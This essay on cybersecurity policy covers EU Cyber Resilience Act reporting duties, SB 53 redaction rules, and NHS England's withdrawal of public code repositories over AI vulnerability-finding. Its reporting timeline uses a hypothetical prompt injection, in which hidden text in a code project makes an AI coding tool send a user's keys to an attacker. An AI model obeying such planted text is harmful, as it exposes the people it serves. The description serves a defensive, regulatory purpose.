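The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", so a manufacturer could comply without listing the libraries that its libraries use. CISA's 2026 minimum elements are more extensive. The Commission may later specify the SBOM's format and contents.

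Manufacturers must also systematically document the vulnerabilities they learn about and relevant information from outsiders. This comes close to requiring an intake log, though the Act doesn't specify the fields. A regulator could ask to see why a company rejected a report about the missing allergies, but the researcher who sent the report has no such right.

The biggest change for the public is that manufacturers will have to disclose the vulnerabilities they fix, rather than fixing them silently. Once a security update is available, they must say what the vulnerability was, which product it affected, how serious it was and what users should do. In justified cases, they may delay disclosure until users have had a chance to install the update. The wording suits installed software better than hosted AI, because a vendor might argue that a new filter on its server is not a security update.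 The required details also don't include the dates of exposure, which Microsoft left out of its EchoLeak record.

### Reporting a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting

The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited them. The manufacturer files three reports through one website, the Single Reporting Platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA runs:

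1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation. It identifies, where applicable, the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. It covers the product, the general nature of the vulnerability and the attack, what the manufacturer has done and what users can do. The manufacturer also indicates how sensitive the information is.
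3. A final report within 14 days of a fix or other protection becoming available. It describes the severity and impact, the fix and anything known about the attacker.

Each report goes to the national incident response team in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions. ENISA normally receives it at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and gives regulators the information they need to enforce the Act.

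Manufacturers use the same process to report severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into an update. The final incident report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

Under the Commission's guidance, as Mondaq explains, a company must assess every warning immediately. The 24 hours begin when it is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, not when it receives the first complaint. It doesn't need to know the root cause. The record of the first assessment is important because a company could otherwise claim to have become aware whenever it liked.

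Suppose a company in Dublin sells an AI coding tool that runs inside a programmer's editor and uses a model on the company's servers. An attacker hides an instruction in a public code project. When a programmer opens the project, the tool follows it and sends the programmer's access keys to the attacker.

| Time (January 2027) | Event | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 12th, 09:40 | A French customer reports a stolen key | Assess the complaint immediately |
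| Tuesday 12th, 14:00 | Engineers find the hidden instruction and the command in the logs | Both clocks start |
| Wednesday 13th, 14:00 | The attack is still possible | Deadline for the early warning to the Irish team and ENISA, listing Ireland, France and Germany |
| Thursday 14th, 11:00 | The company stops the tool from running commands and tells customers to replace their keys | The 14 days for the final report start |
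| Friday 15th, 14:00 | Engineers are working on a permanent fix | Deadline for the fuller notification |
| Monday 25th | A new version asks the programmer to approve each command | The company adds this to its draft final report |
| Thursday 28th, 11:00 | Testing of the new version continues | Deadline for the final report |

The Irish team would forward the notices to the French and German teams. The company must also tell affected customers about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves, but it can omit technical details that would help other attackers. If the company waits too long, the national teams can warn customers directly.

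The deadline for the final report runs from the first effective protection, so the company has to finish its report three days after releasing the new version. For a prompt injection, that report may describe a fix before anyone has properly measured its success rate. A company with neither a fix nor a workaround has no deadline for a final report, although the national team can request updates.

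If a well-meaning researcher had discovered the hidden instruction before any attacker used it, the company would not have had to report anything. Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak either, assuming it was right that nobody had exploited it. The reports will therefore reveal little about how vendors handle most vulnerabilities. But they could give regulators a dated account of when a vendor knew about a weakness in a hosted AI feature and when it acted, which Microsoft's customers never had for EchoLeak.

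### The first three months

ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026 with only a web form, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Companies can't yet send reports directly from their own software. The platform will later accept voluntary reports, including those from researchers.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that someone can file up to 20 reports for a company before the national team has to verify that they represent it. This prevents paperwork from delaying an urgent warning, but it could let a stranger file false reports in a company's name.

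Open-source stewards don't have to report until 11 December 2027. The PHP Foundation therefore had no duty to report the October attacks, even if it counts as a steward. Manufacturers that use PHP in their products did not have this exemption. Palo Alto Networks, for example, would have had to report the takeover of its firewalls if it sells the affected models in the EU and knew about the attacks.

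Attacks on refrigeration systems were another early test. They affected supermarkets in at least 12 European countries in October and November. France had about 700 affected sites, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacurile cibernetice ar putea ajunge în casele oamenilor*. European agencies responded partly by reminding manufacturers of the new reporting duty, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). There seems to be no public information on whether the makers of the refrigeration controls had filed reports. Outsiders also can't tell whether the makers needed to, because an attacker who guessed a shop's password might not have exploited a vulnerability in the product.

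ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. It has until September 2028 to produce its first technical report on trends, and the Commission must assess the platform by the same month. ENISA could publish monthly totals much sooner without naming any product.

Faster reporting also doesn't ensure that organizations install patches promptly. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

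### A central store of unpatched vulnerabilities

The platform collects information about weaknesses that attackers are using and vendors may not have fixed. In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that such a collection would be a tempting target, and they feared that governments would use it for spying. They wanted vendors to report only after a fix was available, and asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks.

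The first concern has a precedent. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed vulnerabilities four years earlier.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, and the Act's articles on reporting contain no ban on intelligence use. They did exempt vulnerabilities that researchers find in good faith, which the experts had also requested. The European Union's Act offers several other safeguards:

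- The first two reports need only general information about the vulnerability and the attack. The manufacturer doesn't have to submit working attack code.
- If no fix exists, ENISA and the national teams may share the information only with people who need it, under strict security rules.
- The first national team can delay sharing a report with other countries on security grounds, for example if the manufacturer is about to release a fix.
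- In especially sensitive cases, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns and the general nature of the attack.

ENISA had the platform's security tested before launch and plans to retest it. If someone breaks into the platform, ENISA must tell the Commission and the national teams, but the Act doesn't require it to tell the public or the manufacturers whose reports were exposed.

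Keeping detail out of the reports is probably the best of these protections, because a thief can't steal details that nobody submitted. But even a short notice has some value to an attacker. A notice that said "Hidden text in code projects makes this tool run commands" would be enough for a skilled person to start looking. Each exploited vulnerability on the platform is already known to at least one attacker, so a leak would do harm by spreading that knowledge to others. The experts' preferred rule would have reduced this danger, but authorities would then have learned about an attack only after their warnings would have been most useful.

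### Two rules for the most capable models

The Cyber Resilience Act was not written with the largest AI developers in mind, and much of what they need to protect, such as unreleased model weights, never reaches a customer. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) address these developers and the protection of such assets.

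| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those whose models pose "systemic risk" | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework |
| Security record | The attackers that the company aims to stop, and its defences against them | How the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering |
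| Who gets the full text | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody routinely |
| What the public gets | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | The framework, possibly with redactions |

The EU code gives a regulator much more to check. A company must commit to stopping particular kinds of attackers, including its own employees, and the AI Office can compare that goal with the company's defences. The public may see very little of this. In California, anyone can read the framework, but officials may not read the parts the company removed.

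### What SB 53 requires when a company redacts

Under SB 53, a developer may remove information from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the nature of the removed information and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

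A useful note might be, "We removed two paragraphs on the alarms that detect copying of model weights, because an intruder could use the details to avoid detection." Readers would then know which claim lacks public evidence. They would learn almost nothing from "Some details omitted for security," but a company might still defend that wording by citing the exception for secrecy.

A larger gap is that the rule applies only to text a company removes from a document. A company that describes its security in general terms from the start has nothing to redact, so two frameworks with no redactions could differ greatly in how much they disclose.

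Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. The framework covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The company's separate risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed in October 2026, better illustrate what redaction can hide, whether or not SB 53 applies to them.

In a note of the kind SB 53 requires, Anthropic could have disclosed that it had removed examples of monitoring, and why, but the note would not have shown that the examples were unfavourable. Readers learned that only because Anthropic let METR read the material and METR published its opinion. SB 53 doesn't require a company to show its redactions to an independent reader, but any developer could do so and ask the reader to state publicly whether the missing text would change a reasonable person's conclusions.

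## NHS England's closed code repositories

In May 2026, NHS England, the central body of the English health service, began withdrawing source code from public view without explaining each removal. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to justify what it removes from a published document. NHS England's teams had published code on GitHub for years so that other organisations could inspect and reuse it. Most of this code is ordinary health software rather than AI, but NHS England closed it because of what AI can do with source code. The case therefore tests whether hiding implementation detail protects a system.

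### The order of 29 April

The decision came after Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, director of the Software Stewardship Lab, alerted NHS England to vulnerabilities in open-source software that the NHS uses, according to the health service magazine HSJ (2026). The Lab, a non-profit with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had used the model to find them. Harbuz said the flaws were "not unique to the NHS", but that attackers who exploited them could seriously affect services the public relies on.

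On 29 April, NHS England issued an internal note, SDLC-8, requiring every repository to be private from 11 May unless its Engineering Board approved "an explicit and exceptional need" for public access. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the reasoning that public repositories can reveal design decisions, configuration and context, and that models such as Mythos can take in and reason about code on a large scale. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary. NHS England gave no end date and published no list of closed or exempt repositories, as Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře* points out.

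AI may not have been the only reason NHS England closed its repositories. In December 2025, about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, NHS England removed its open-source policy pages from its website. It called this a routine clean-up, but a source working with the organisation attributed the removal to security concerns and a belief that NHS England lacked the capacity to maintain open-source software (Digital Health News, *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*).

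There was no official list, so outsiders had to count the repositories that disappeared. By 17 May, their counts ranged from nearly 200 to over 850, according to *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026). Some of the difference may come from what each source counted. An independent website's page on *NHS England* lists 1,287 repositories, of which only 371 are active, so including abandoned projects could make a count much larger.

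Copies of the code already existed. In *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026), Terence Eden wrote that he had helped to back up every NHS repository and that the licences allow anyone to republish them. Eden used to be head of open technology at NHSX, a former NHS digital unit, and helped write the policies that the order reversed. Another volunteer keeps an archive of code that British government bodies have withdrawn. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) found that the archive contained mostly web code, data analysis and miscellaneous items.

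### The government's guidance on open code

On 14 May, three days after the order took effect, the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They did not name NHS England, but they rejected closing code by default. They recommended that public bodies keep code open unless they have a specific reason not to, and set a minimum standard for code and the system that runs it:

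- A named owner and a maintenance plan.
- A contact for vulnerability reports and a process for triage.
- No passwords or keys in the code, and no operational details that would make an attack materially easier.
- Evidence of secure design, such as threat modelling.
- Automatic tools that update components and scan for vulnerabilities and secrets.
- Deadlines for patching serious vulnerabilities, and the ability to show that the team meets them.
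- A clear label on unmaintained code, and an owner for any service that still runs it.

A team that falls short should fix the system or retire it. GDS and the department say that making the code private is not an appropriate remedy for missing owners or slow patching.

A team that meets the standard may still close code if publishing it would create "a specific, credible route to harm". It must then write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publication would add and how the harm would realistically happen. The exception should be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved. Under SDLC-8, teams had to justify keeping code open.

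The guidance also concedes that publishing source code "can modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", and that AI may increase this effect, especially where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. GDS and the department draw on user research for their view of the risk but give no figure for "modestly".

### The case for closing the code

The best evidence for closing the repositories comes from the government's own tests. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which is part of the same department's work with the National Cyber Security Centre, ran weekly sessions in which staff used AI to scan public government code. In a month, teams from nine organisations found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, according to the Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Some were critical and could have let an attacker bypass a login or run code on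 a server. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who checked the findings, but a criminal group could have scanned the same repositories for similar fees.

Anyone could trigger one of the critical weaknesses by posting a comment on a public repository. Making that repository private would have blocked the attack even before anyone fixed the fault.

Source code is probably more useful to someone attacking a hosted service than to someone attacking an app. An attacker can download an app and reverse-engineer the compiled program, much as researchers can with the software behind WhatsApp's Private Processing. If a program runs only on NHS servers, an attacker normally sees only its responses. The source code would show which checks the program makes and which it lacks.

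Delaying attackers is also more valuable when repairs are slow. Breached.company's *UK government admits systemic cybersecurity failure after years of devastating breaches* recounts a January 2025 National Audit Office report that assessors had found significant gaps in the resilience of 58 critical government IT systems. These systems belonged to government departments, not hospitals, but health services have old systems too. If a team needs three months to install a patch, anything that slows attackers' search for the flaw could prevent a break-in.

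This argument still has some force even though copies exist. An archive made in May lacks any code NHS England has written since, and it becomes less accurate as engineers change the older code. Closure could therefore protect new code better than old code. Saif Abed of the security consultancy AbedGraham called the closure a "sensible temporary step" in Digital Health News, but he expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to reduce that threat.

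### The case for keeping it open

Hiding code doesn't fix its flaws, and attackers can find many of them without seeing the code. They can send unusual inputs to a running service, examine the code a website sends to browsers, or look for flaws in components that thousands of organisations share. The PHP vulnerabilities, for example, led the British government to take 32 services offline, according to LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'*. Making the services' own code private would not have removed the flaws in PHP. Harbuz, whose warning prompted the NHS order, told HSJ that restricting access "will not improve security".

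Outside scrutiny finds real problems. Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used ordinary Claude models on a laptop to examine 349 repositories from 33 public bodies. He found flaws in about two thirds of them, including more than 100 serious ones, according to Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026). The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, had left a working credential on GitHub for 18 months. Anyone who found it could have read and changed files across the organisation. The Inspectorate told ITPro that it revoked the credential within 20 minutes of his report and found no data breach (*Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*).

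Both sides can cite that case, because the repository being public allowed Nesbitt-Smith to report the credential but also gave criminals 18 months to find it. He argues that closing repositories before fixing them would be the worst outcome, since attackers probably already have copies. A copied credential keeps working until someone cancels it, even if the original page is taken down. He also found an administrator's key in the code that Scotland's open data portal sent to every visitor, so closing the portal's repository would have left that key exposed.

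Openness also made the government's own scanning easier. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says staff could share published code with AI companies after minimal extra review, because it had passed checks before publication. The centre plans to scan private code next, but that will need more preparation.

Withdrawing code also affects other public bodies, which can no longer build on later versions of it and may pay to write the same software again. The withdrawn NHS repositories include software for vaccination and screening, documentation on how systems exchange data, and the code behind some health statistics. A researcher who questions one of those statistics may now be unable to check the current calculation.

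Eden's best example of safe publication is the NHS Covid contact-tracing app, whose code went online as soon as the app was available to the public. He says the published code caused no security incidents, even though millions of people used the app and hostile states had reason to study it. But the app was a single well-staffed national project, so it is weak evidence about hundreds of less prominent ones.

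Kimmich and John also argue that keeping code private until the danger from one restricted model passes makes little sense, because similar models will soon be available to anyone. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four or five months earlier. Their argument works against a "temporary" closure with no end date, but it is less persuasive against a short one if engineers use the time to fix what the models would find.

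### What research can settle

The government asked the University of Greenwich to review research on the cybersecurity of open-source software and open-source AI. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) screened 14,561 academic records from 2020 to 2026 and included 43. It also reviewed 172 non-academic records, such as standards and government reports, and analysed activity on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

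They found significant gaps in the evidence, particularly on how open-source AI developers govern the projects that others build on. The small number of included studies doesn't prove this by itself, because systematic reviews normally discard most search results. But neither policy rests on settled research, especially for AI.

Researchers could directly test how much source code helps attackers. Two teams would attack test copies of the same services with the same model, budget and deadline, but only one would get the source code. Researchers could then compare how many real vulnerabilities each team found and how long it took. They would need to repeat the test on websites, phone apps and old server software, since source code may help much more with some than with others. Neither NHS England nor GDS appears to have published such a comparison.

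Until someone does, the evidence favours openness for most of this code. Many of the known flaws had ordinary remedies, and making code private doesn't remove copies people already have. The case for closing new server code is stronger when a team knows it can't patch quickly, but the team should then also have a dated plan for improving its patching speed.

### The months since the guidance

NHS England has not reversed its policy, and the closures have continued well beyond the first weeks. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reports that at least 152 more repositories disappeared from their public addresses between the beginning of September and late November. He puts the total since May at roughly a third of the repositories in four NHS-related organisations. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for open code, and it is not possible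 to tell from a missing address why a repository is no longer there.

Opponents have gathered more than 2,000 signatures on one petition and started another to Parliament. Eden's freedom of information request for NHS England's internal discussions was still pending in September. Kimmich and John say the decision had no published threat model. They also say the May guidance had little effect because GDS's government-wide standards are enforced inconsistently and NHS England has considerable independence.

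The government has meanwhile expanded its use of AI to search for flaws. On 1 December, officials said the Project Dromos pilot had found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. Departments had fixed all the critical ones, and officials found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. The government is spending another £24 million on such defences.

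A day earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said there were indications that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and had ordered a review of government cyber defences. No public account seems to link that attack to published source code.

### Which details help a checker, and which help an attacker

SDLC-8 treats source code, architecture and configuration as one risk, but they should be handled differently because a checker rarely needs the details that are most useful to an attacker.

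| Detail | Value to a checker | Value to an attacker | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | None; the result of a scan for secrets is enough | Immediate access | Keep them out of every repository, and cancel any that leak |
| Live configuration, such as server addresses and alarm thresholds | Shows that a protection is switched on | Shows where to start and how to avoid the alarm | Publish a sample with invented values, and show the real file to an auditor |
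| Unpatched weaknesses | Shows the current risk | May provide a way in | Tell those who can fix them, and publish after the fix or an agreed time |
| Design documents | Show how data moves and where the protections are | Save some time | Publish them without live addresses |
| Test results | Show which protections someone has tried to break | Little if the test passed, a lot if it failed | Publish passes with their dates, and failures after the fix |

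Deleting a password from the latest version of a file leaves it in the repository's history, so the owner has to cancel the password. After that, the old copy is harmless, and the owner can safely publish an account of the mistake.

An organisation can also publish a list of what it withholds. Help Net Security reports that CISA's 2026 open-source guide recommends an inventory stating whether each piece of internally developed software will be public, shared within government or withheld. A public inventory of this kind would have settled the dispute over how many repositories NHS England closed, without revealing any code.

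For code that a team does withhold, the threat model required by the May guidance could fit in a few lines. Suppose an NHS team runs a program that looks for false claims to free prescriptions. Its entry might read:

> We are withholding one file, which contains the limits that trigger a fraud check. Someone making false claims could use it to stay just below those limits. The rest of the program is public. The fraud team approved withholding the file on 1 December 2026 and will review that decision by 1 June 2027.

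Anyone could see how much the team had withheld and whether the review was late. An auditor with access to the file could check that it contains only the limits and test whether the program catches false claims.
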